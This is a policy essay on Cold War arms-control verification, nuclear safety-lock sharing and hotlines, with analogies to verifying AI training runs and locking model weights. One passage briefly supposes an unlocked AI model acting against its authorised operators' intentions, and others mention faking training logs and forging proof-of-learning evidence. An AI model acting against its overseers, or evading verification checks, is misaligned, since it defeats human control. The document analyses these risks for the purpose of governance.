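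From this work, Soviet seismologists concluded that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres away could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons and locate them to within 3 to 5 kilometres. With data from the later official experiment, specialists from both countries also concluded that tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had already known most of this, and the project mattered more as a public demonstration.

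The project impressed the US House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC, which had an obvious interest in saying so, said the project had influenced several moderate members. Negotiators dropped the measure shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

### The official experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. American officials said the result was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock.

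The method's accuracy depends on the host's honesty. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. Soviet experts argued that the method worked well for measuring a country's own tests but not those of a country that might cheat. It also needs advance notice, so it cannot detect a secret test. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations would do about as well.

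The two governments decided to test the methods together. Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats and designed the Joint Verification Experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Each country set off one explosion at its own test site, and both sides measured the yield there. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) announced the Nevada test on 17 August, and the Semipalatinsk test followed on 14 September.

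In Nevada, CORRTEX measured a yield of between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have exceeded the limit. Distant Soviet stations, using the kind of seismic instruments American officials had dismissed, measured 140. Both results were consistent with a legal test, since 140 kilotons is well within CORRTEX's stated error. The US chief negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit. American officials, who had for years treated high seismic readings as signs of Soviet cheating, had to explain why a high reading of their own test did not show a violation.

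The US government refused to publish the data from the Semipalatinsk test. Cochran later testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to release it. A former American ambassador replied that the negotiators had never agreed to release it. In this respect the private project was more useful to outside scientists, who could read its results in journals.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they quote a former Pentagon official who said the same. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted such a ban. Even so, the experiment gave both governments practice in letting a rival's technicians work beside a nuclear device.

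### A warhead on the Black Sea

The 1989 experiment dealt with sea-launched cruise missiles. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit them because American ones could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. The Americans objected that inspectors could not tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive checks. Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test this claim, and with Gorbachev's backing Velikhov obtained the cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July.

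Soviet sailors loaded a nuclear-armed missile into one of the ship's launchers. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter sensed the warhead's neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. On deck, American and Soviet physicists measured its gamma rays with cooled germanium detectors. Soviet physicists later revealed that they had already flown the neutron detector over American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

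The neutrons a warhead emits come mainly from plutonium-240, which makes up a small part of its plutonium and whose atoms sometimes split on their own. The detector also counts neutrons from cosmic rays, so a distant warhead shows up only as a slight excess. If the background is 20 counts a second and the warhead adds 2, random variation of about √20, or 4.5, hides the extra counts in any one second. Over a minute, the warhead adds 120 counts to a background of 1,200, which varies by about √1,200, or 35, so the excess becomes fairly clear. A helicopter that flies past quickly has little time to count, so it needs a large detector to collect enough neutrons.

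Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at particular energies that identify them, but a detailed measurement may also reveal something about the warhead's design. Gamma-ray and neutron detection are both much better at showing that a warhead is present than that it is absent. Water or plastic shielding blocks many neutrons, and a warhead made only with enriched uranium emits few.

### What the treaties adopted

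In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. The rules allowed measurements at the test site, inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force in December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

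The seismic work lasted longer. In April 1988, American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy started a joint network, with about 20 stations planned on Soviet territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of 170 seismic stations. The treaty has not entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues note that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

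The experiments' effect on American accusations is harder to judge. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. Better data may have contributed to this change, but US-Soviet relations had also improved greatly.

The Black Sea measurements did not lead to a limit on cruise missiles verified by radiation checks. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships, but without inspections. The 2010 New START treaty let inspectors use radiation detectors, but only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

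### What an AI agreement would measure

An AI equivalent of the 150-kiloton limit might be a limit on the compute used to train a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent and describes research on AI verification as a suitable area for rivals to cooperate.

A data centre gives off signals that can be detected from far away, such as heat and electricity use. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site has about 71,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But a large training run is far harder to recognise than an underground explosion, because the site's electricity use would look much the same whether the operators were training one large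 model, training a hundred small ones or answering customers' questions.

Verifying a training run would therefore probably require cooperation inside the data centre, as CORRTEX did at the test site. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that works roughly like this:

1. Chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training.
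2. The developer keeps a log of the run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick some chips, check that their fingerprints match the log, and rerun parts of the training to see whether they get the same result.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train a model on hidden ones.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a random sample of the logged work. If a developer has faked a share f of the log, inspectors who check n random segments will miss the fraud with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of the log faked, 300 checks would find it about 95% of the time. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a fake and that the inspectors know about all the chips. Unregistered chips would be the AI version of a secret test, and inspectors could not detect them by checking the log.

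Researchers have tested parts of this on small models. A 2021 method called proof-of-learning reran segments of training for image classifiers, but other researchers showed the next year how to forge its evidence with little computation. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to check which data a model had learned from, using GPT-2 and other small language models. Their methods caught a range of attempts to cheat.

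Training reruns have their own measurement error, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow during training. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got three types of Nvidia chip to reproduce the training of a 117-million-parameter model exactly. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger and train on many thousands of chips.

Developers would also object to showing a rival their data and model weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could in principle solve this. But in a 2024 test, one such system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of 10 million parameters, and a real training run has many thousands of steps. A more practical option may be a sealed computer that engineers from both countries have inspected and that reports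 only whether the checks passed.

### Verification hardware and the chip controls

Some of the equipment should be easy to export. A power meter or a device that records network traffic falls well below the limits on chip performance, though a device that encrypts its records could fall under separate American controls on encryption.

The computers for rerunning training are harder to arrange. In the earlier example, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations was divided into 100,000 segments. Rerunning 300 of them would take 100 good AI chips about five days. If these were H100s, American inspectors would generally need a licence to take them to China. Using the Chinese data centre's own chips would avoid the licence but leave the inspectors dependent on machines their hosts control. The inspectors could also work in a third country, if the Chinese developer allowed its data to leave China.

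Checks built into the chips raise a different problem, because they can also help enforce export controls. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could help inspectors count declared chips and help BIS catch smugglers.

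China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Bucknall and colleagues list backdoors in jointly developed systems among the risks of cooperation. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about American inspection hardware. Engineers could ease this concern by publishing the full design and letting each country build its own copies. The fundamental research exclusion would usually cover talks about such a design, but not shipment of the finished machine.

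## Sharing nuclear safety devices with rivals

Letting a rival build its own copy of a published design has a Cold War precedent. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, told an arms control conference at the University of Michigan that American nuclear weapons were getting a new kind of lock. The Kennedy administration hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it too. Twenty years later Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with such locks, and the United States refused.

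Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States helps some rivals with nuclear safety devices and not others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), Ding attributes much of the difference to the devices themselves.

### How the devices work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. American interest in such locks grew after December 1960, when the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew visited an air base in Europe and saw a single young sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with American bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

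A PAL is a switch in the arming circuit that stays open until it receives the right code. According to the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive, two different codes must be entered at nearly the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone. The first models had a four-digit code, and a thief who tried one combination every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later models have longer codes and lock up after a few wrong attempts. A thief with five attempts at a six-digit code would have a 5 in a million chance of guessing it.

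An environmental sensing device keeps the arming circuit open until it detects the motion of a real launch or drop. Suppose a missile warhead must accelerate at 50 metres per second squared for 20 seconds, gaining 1,000 metres per second of speed, before the switch closes. A truck crash might produce ten times that acceleration, but only for a tenth of a second. The change in speed would be just 50 metres per second, so the switch would stay open. A thief who had the warhead but no missile would also struggle to sustain the required acceleration.

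Both devices exist in simple and complex versions. An early PAL was close to an add-on, and an engineer could understand it from a short description. But a thief might bypass an add-on by rewiring the weapon, so American designers later built the lock deep into the warhead. They also surrounded the firing circuits with "strong links", which block stray electricity, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. Nobody can fit such a system to a foreign warhead without knowing how that warhead works. Explaining the American version would also reveal something about American warheads, perhaps including how to defeat the lock.

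### Ideas and know-how

Ding argues that a state can share a simple safety device just by describing the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could block the arming circuit, they could design one themselves. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to work together, close to the secrets of warhead design. Neither government will allow that unless it trusts the people involved, and Ding says this trust comes from regular contact between the engineers. Without that contact, Ding expects the countries not to share a complex device, even if it would make both safer.

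| Recipient | Years | Device | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Very little | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |

The Soviet case is useful because the United States shared information while relations were bad. McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis, while CoCom was keeping far less sensitive technology from Soviet buyers. The speech posed almost no risk to the United States, since knowing that American weapons had locks did not help anyone open the locks.

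The speech's effect on Soviet conduct is less certain. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but Soviet leaders already insisted on tight central control of their warheads and might have wanted locks anyway.

### The exchange with Russia

Contact between American and Russian weapons scientists began in earnest with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Evgeny Avrorin, a scientist at one of the Russian design institutes, called trust its most important result, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). Avrorin's colleagues had worried that the cables for measuring the explosion would also pick up an electromagnetic pulse that revealed secrets about the device. At first they could not explain their concern without revealing the same secrets. The two sides eventually agreed to filter out the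 high-frequency part of the pulse, which they did not need to measure the yield.

In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Viktor Mikhailov, soon to be Russia's atomic energy minister, asked the US government for help with warhead safety. The United States supplied accident-resistant containers and armoured Kevlar blankets for moving warheads, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. A year later, Russian visitors to Los Alamos raised the more delicate subject of taking warheads apart. The American laboratories got no quick answer from Washington, so they began smaller projects under existing permissions. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 under way, together worth $500,000.

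Formal negotiations then took only three short rounds, and the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) on 16 December 1994. Paul White of Los Alamos attributed the speed to the trust the scientists had already built, which is close to what Ding's theory predicts.

However, WSSX did not provide for sharing the inner workings of a modern PAL. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed only unclassified information on three subjects: safety during dismantlement, protection of warheads "through external means", and what each country should let people publish about warhead design. This covers containers, railway cars and alarms, but not a lock buried in the arming circuit. Ding counts Russia as a case of sharing, and a good deal was shared, but the case is weaker evidence than the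 table suggests for the idea that contact can persuade a government to share the most complex devices.

The engineers still discussed sensitive matters. In 2000, scientists from Lawrence Livermore described how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove explosive stuck to warhead parts. The Russian specialists said the United States had "given us a gift". Russian institutes also developed a system that monitored the condition of a warhead in its container, and tested it in storage, on trucks and on trains at a defence ministry site near St Petersburg.

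The American government practised technology denial throughout. After talks with Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, Mikhailov believed that Russia would get modern high-speed computers, which both countries wanted for maintaining their weapons without nuclear tests. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer. Jerry Freedman, a Sandia engineer then working in Washington, said this remained a sore point for years. The safety exchange continued, and the two governments renewed it in 2000. This is one of the clearest examples of a government refusing a partner powerful hardware while helping it with safety, although Russia was no longer the rival the Soviet Union had been.

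The exchange had begun to shrink by 2003, as Washington cut funding and permitted fewer topics, and the two sides disagreed over legal liability. By the end, the engineers were meeting once a year to present papers. They still trusted each other, so a loss of trust between them doesn't explain the decline.

### China's request and the laboratory exchanges

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the contact with China. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) is the fullest account available, though he had a personal stake in the programme and thinks its critics were wrong.

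The contact began earlier than Ding's dates imply. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, Agnew told the Chinese physicist K. C. Wang that his main interest was "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. An invitation followed, and in 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The Chinese scientists there asked for help with PALs, which Agnew had promoted after seeing the sentry in Europe.

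Agnew took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This was a weak reason. The treaty's ban on helping other countries make or acquire nuclear weapons doesn't cover countries that exploded one before 1967, as China had in 1964. A lock also doesn't help anyone make a bomb. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

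Visits continued, and some were partly intelligence work. Five Americans went to Lop Nur in 1990, and their Chinese hosts showed them round although they knew that three of the visitors were connected with analysing foreign weapons programmes.

Hecker visited Chinese weapons institutes twice in 1994. Los Alamos scientists had concluded that China built its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. American designers aim for a chance of less than one in a million that such an accident would cause one. China's weapons also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that can survive a fire or crash.

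The safety problem was therefore real, and Chinese scientists said they wanted to work on it. Hecker recommended four areas of cooperation, including weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. A group of six agencies supervised it. Most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker writes that under these rules Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

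The remaining cooperation was useful but modest. The laboratories held workshops from 1996, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear materials.

The exchanges collapsed in 1999. A US House committee under Christopher Cox had widened its investigation of American satellite companies that used Chinese rockets to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The New York Times reported the suspicions in March, and the government fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

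A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the intelligence agencies. By Hecker's account, the panel agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also said laboratory contacts could be valuable for weapons safety and asked for a separate assessment of them. Congress was not receptive. American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories completely.

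### Politics or missing contact

Ding's explanation fits some of this history. In 1982 relations were good and Washington was helping China to modernise, yet it refused to provide the lock. American and Chinese engineers had hardly met, and no group of American specialists could vouch for the Chinese or say what could safely be shared. With Russia, such a group existed and started work before the government had decided.

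But the Chinese case also shows why the effect of contact is hard to isolate. American engineers had little contact with Chinese weapons designers in the late 1990s largely because the State Department had restricted it for political reasons. If politics affects both contact and sharing, the two can be correlated even when contact itself has little effect on sharing.

Events after 1999 are stronger evidence that politics was the obstacle. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, wanted the same. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington that they had been legal, but not that they had been beneficial,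 because so many officials believed the Cox report. That disagreement kept the laboratory exchanges from ever resuming, even though the people involved had known each other for ten years.

The general had personal reasons for insisting. Hu told Hecker that many Chinese people had believed the American accusations, and that the scientists who had built China's weapons were treated with something close to contempt, even by family and friends. The espionage accusations had made cooperation look naive in Washington and had insulted the people in China who would have to cooperate.

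Washington's refusal did not stop China from improving its weapons. By Hecker's account, China claimed to have demonstrated less sensitive explosives in a nuclear test in July 1996. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and by 1994 Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia had helped China with permissive action links (PALs). If so, China got these locks anyway, and the United States lost the chance to learn how they worked.

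Civilian cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive materials. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford ran unofficial technical work on nuclear and radiological terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) traces this work to long relationships between scientists in the two countries. A joint training centre near Beijing opened in 2016. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), but the centre hosted an unofficial meeting in July 2026. Early contact did not protect official cooperation from politics, but it left people who could continue working together unofficially.

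### Pakistan and the objections to helping

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the September 2001 attacks it was an American partner, and American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani bomb. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had not shared permissive action links (PALs).

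One reason was the fear that a safer weapon would lead to riskier behaviour. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, a crude but effective protection against a rogue officer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American policymakers feared Pakistan would respond to better locks by keeping its weapons at higher readiness.

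This fear is more plausible when a device reduces only one of several dangers. Suppose each ready weapon carries one unit of risk from unauthorised use and one unit from everything else, such as fires and mistaken orders. Ten ready weapons carry 20 units. A lock that removes 95% of the risk of unauthorised use brings the total down to 10.5. But if Pakistan feels safe enough to keep 30 weapons ready, the total rises to 31.5, because the lock doesn't reduce the other risks. The benefit is gone once 20 weapons are ready. American planners would have had to guess how many weapons Pakistan would make ready with the lock and how many without it. Pakistan's decision probably depended more on India's forces than on locks.

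Critics also objected that giving Pakistan advanced safety technology would reward proliferation, because Pakistan had defied the United States by testing nuclear weapons. But it seems very unlikely that any government would build a nuclear arsenal and endure sanctions just to receive safety technology. The non-proliferation treaty was a more serious obstacle to helping Pakistan than to helping China, because Pakistan had tested far too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state.

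Pakistani officials also suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch", according to The New York Times. A PAL is an especially bad device to accept from a foreign government because its purpose is to stop a weapon from working. Inspection cannot completely rule out a hidden function in a complicated circuit, and an arsenal that another country might be able to turn off is a poor deterrent.

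When American and Russian engineers developed monitoring systems, they got around this problem by having each country build its own and give the other a copy to test. The Russian institute tested the American system, Sandia tested the Russian one, and they found that the two did much the same job. Neither country had to rely on the other's hardware to guard its warheads, and each had some evidence that the other's system worked. This approach requires the recipient to be able to build such a system. Russia clearly could, but Pakistan would have needed more help and so would have had more to fear.

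### What four cases can show

Good relations alone do not explain the four outcomes, since the United States shared a device with a hostile Soviet Union and withheld one from a friendly Pakistan. Ding's combination of complexity and contact fits all four, but so does the much simpler explanation that the United States shared when it had the most to gain. Both cases of sharing were with the Soviet Union or, later, Russia, which had the only arsenal capable of destroying the United States. American leaders therefore had more to gain from the safety of that arsenal than from the safety of China's or Pakistan's, so H in the inequality at the start was much larger.

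The outcomes of the four cases are not enough to show which explanation is right. Officials' statements at the time are better evidence, but they are mixed. White's account of the Russian negotiations supports Ding. Hecker's account of the Chinese ones mostly points to fear of espionage, although that fear may have been stronger because so few officials knew the Chinese scientists. The Pakistani case hardly tests the theory, because there were many reasons for refusal that would each have been enough, including the law, the concern about readiness and Pakistan's own suspicion.

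In the 1970s American scientists secretly helped French warhead designers, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. To stay within American law, they often used "negative guidance". The French described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This method passes on some tacit knowledge without handing over a design. However, France was an ally, and a rival would be much less willing to describe its warheads first.

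Contact between engineers seems to help once political leaders want to cooperate or at least don't object. It lets the two sides move quickly and learn what they can share. There is little sign that it can overcome determined political opposition.

### A permissive action link for AI

The nuclear precedent has inspired calls for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", a safety technology that the United States would want China to have. RAND draws the same lesson from these cases as Ding and recommends that American and Chinese AI specialists get to know each other now, in case their governments need them later. The advice is sensible, but the Cox report is a reason not to expect too much from it.

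A developer can build a literal permissive action link (PAL) for AI by encrypting a model's weights and dividing the key among five officers so that any three can unlock the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key this way in 1979, using a parabola. Each officer holds one point on the parabola, and the key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Three officers can recover the key because exactly one parabola passes through any three points (as long as no two are directly above each other). Two officers who combine their points learn nothing about the key, because every possible key matches some parabola through those points. The method is public, and Chinese engineers can implement it without American help or hardware.

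Other AI safety measures are simple in the same sense. A rule that two people must approve any change to a military system is easy to describe and copy. So is a check that stops a drone from arming its weapon unless its position, height and the time match an authorised mission, which is effectively an environmental sensing device. A form for reporting AI accidents is also easy to share, and the United States could learn from China here. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting.

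A useful test for sharing a safety measure is whether a rival's engineers could rebuild it from a few pages without seeing the original system. Training a model to behave well fails this test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that would get higher ratings. The basic method is public, but good results depend on the instructions to the raters, the choice of examples and many small engineering decisions. This knowledge is tacit, and it also makes the model a better product. RAND adds that the method can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as any other values.

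Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also hard to separate from the system as a whole. Researchers have to work with a model's internal numbers, and RAND notes that their discoveries have occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore thinks incident reporting and risk management are safer subjects for cooperation than technical work.

The simple measures mostly guard against unauthorised use. A code does not help if authorised officers unlock a model and it then acts against their intentions. Guarding against that requires changes to the model itself, or close monitoring by people who understand it, and these methods are among the hardest to share.

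A lock is also less secure on a model than on a warhead. A thief who steals a locked warhead still has to defeat the lock, and has only one warhead. A model's weights have to be unlocked while it is running, and an intruder who copies them then can run as many copies of the model, anywhere, as the available chips allow.

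## Hotlines and incident agreements

An emergency line between two governments only carries messages, unlike a lock built into a warhead. It requires a circuit, people at both ends and some agreement about when to use it, and almost none of this helps anyone build a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such arrangements between 1963 and 1987, while CoCom restricted Soviet trade.

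### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials in Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Ambassador Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August.

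Despite its popular image as a red telephone, the hotline carried only text. A message from Washington took this route:

1. An operator in the Pentagon typed it in English on a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends each letter as electrical pulses.
2. A cipher machine scrambled the pulses.
3. The signal went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio link through Tangier served as a backup.
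4. A matching cipher machine in Moscow unscrambled the signal, and a teleprinter supplied by the United States printed the English text.

The Soviet side replied in Russian and supplied Cyrillic teleprinters for the Pentagon, so each side read the other leader's own words and did its own translation. The hotline carried about 66 words a minute, at which speed Khrushchev's message would have taken 45 minutes to send.

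Neither government wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets, so they used a commercial cipher machine from a Norwegian company, Standard Telefon og Kabelfabrik. The machine combined each letter with random digits from a paper tape. Suppose the letter is 10100 in teleprinter code and the next five digits on the tape are 01101. The machine adds them digit by digit, without carrying, and sends 11001. The receiving machine adds the same tape digits and gets 10100 back.

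An eavesdropper who intercepts 11001 learns nothing about the letter behind it, because for every letter there is a tape that would turn 11001 into that letter. This is true only if the tape is random, secret and never reused. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and sent copies to the other capital through its embassy. Soviet engineers could take the machine apart without learning anything about American codes.

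Later versions of the hotline needed slightly more technology. In July 1984, when American controls on computers were strict, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax machines so that they could send maps. The United States agreed to supply encryption devices that used microprocessors and read random data from floppy disks. This exception carried little risk because the devices were few, modest and meant for one job.

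Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages from literature. These tests mattered because the cable was fragile; a Finnish farmer once cut it with a plough.

The best-documented use of the hotline came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When the first message from the Soviet premier, Kosygin, arrived, the US defence secretary, McNamara, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and had to order an extension to the White House. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the planes heading for the war zone might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action if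 Israel did not stop fighting.

In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev answered the next day. Carter tightened technology controls within a week, but the hotline stayed open.

### Nuclear accidents and missile warnings

A hotline works better if both governments know when to use it. The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 required each government to notify the other immediately of two kinds of event that could create a risk of nuclear war. One was an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The other was the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems, or of interference with those systems. Each government also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

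A government could call without knowing what had happened or accepting blame. But the wording left it to judge whether an event was dangerous enough to report, and both governments stayed silent about serious false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program into the live system. Brezhnev complained to Carter after the story reached the press. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. In both cases, officers recognised the error within minutes, after which a call would mainly have embarrassed the government making it.

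### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships had often followed and crowded each other, and had sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Its rules were practical:

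- Ships had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.
- Crews could not practise attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Pilots could not fly aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
- Each navy had to announce dangerous exercises on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead.

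The two navies had to share only a signal book. Naval attachés handled complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. Because sailors ran these meetings in private, they could admit a mistake without causing a diplomatic scandal.

The US Navy counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The Soviet navy meanwhile grew and sailed farther from home, so encounters probably became more common, which makes the drop more impressive. However, the navy did the counting itself, and what officers report as serious can change. Better relations may also explain some of the early decline, but not why incidents stayed fairly low after 1979.

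The yearly reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed but did not end the reviews. The agreement was weakest against deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

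### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, mainly for routine messages such as missile launch notices and arms control data. Staff worked around the clock from April 1988. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Routine traffic keeps operators in practice and makes an unusual message easier to notice.

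The centres are also the closest precedent for an AI alert. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for questions about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia about its interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have several hotlines and incident agreements. They agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. They also began regular talks on maritime safety in 1998 and adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015.

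American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts in emergencies. Lim and Kok write that this happened in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed on Hainan, and Chinese officials did not return American diplomats' calls for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

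In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who refused the call. His ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

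The rules for encounters also have a mixed record. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts that November. China also warned the United States before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so Chinese officials sometimes give notice when they can plan the message.

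Chinese officers and scholars have given several reasons for disliking crisis lines:

- **Rules may encourage risky behaviour.** American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones operate near America's. Safety rules could make these patrols easier to sustain, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan better nuclear locks.
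- **Uncertainty can deter.** If American commanders don't know how a confrontation will end, they may stay farther away.
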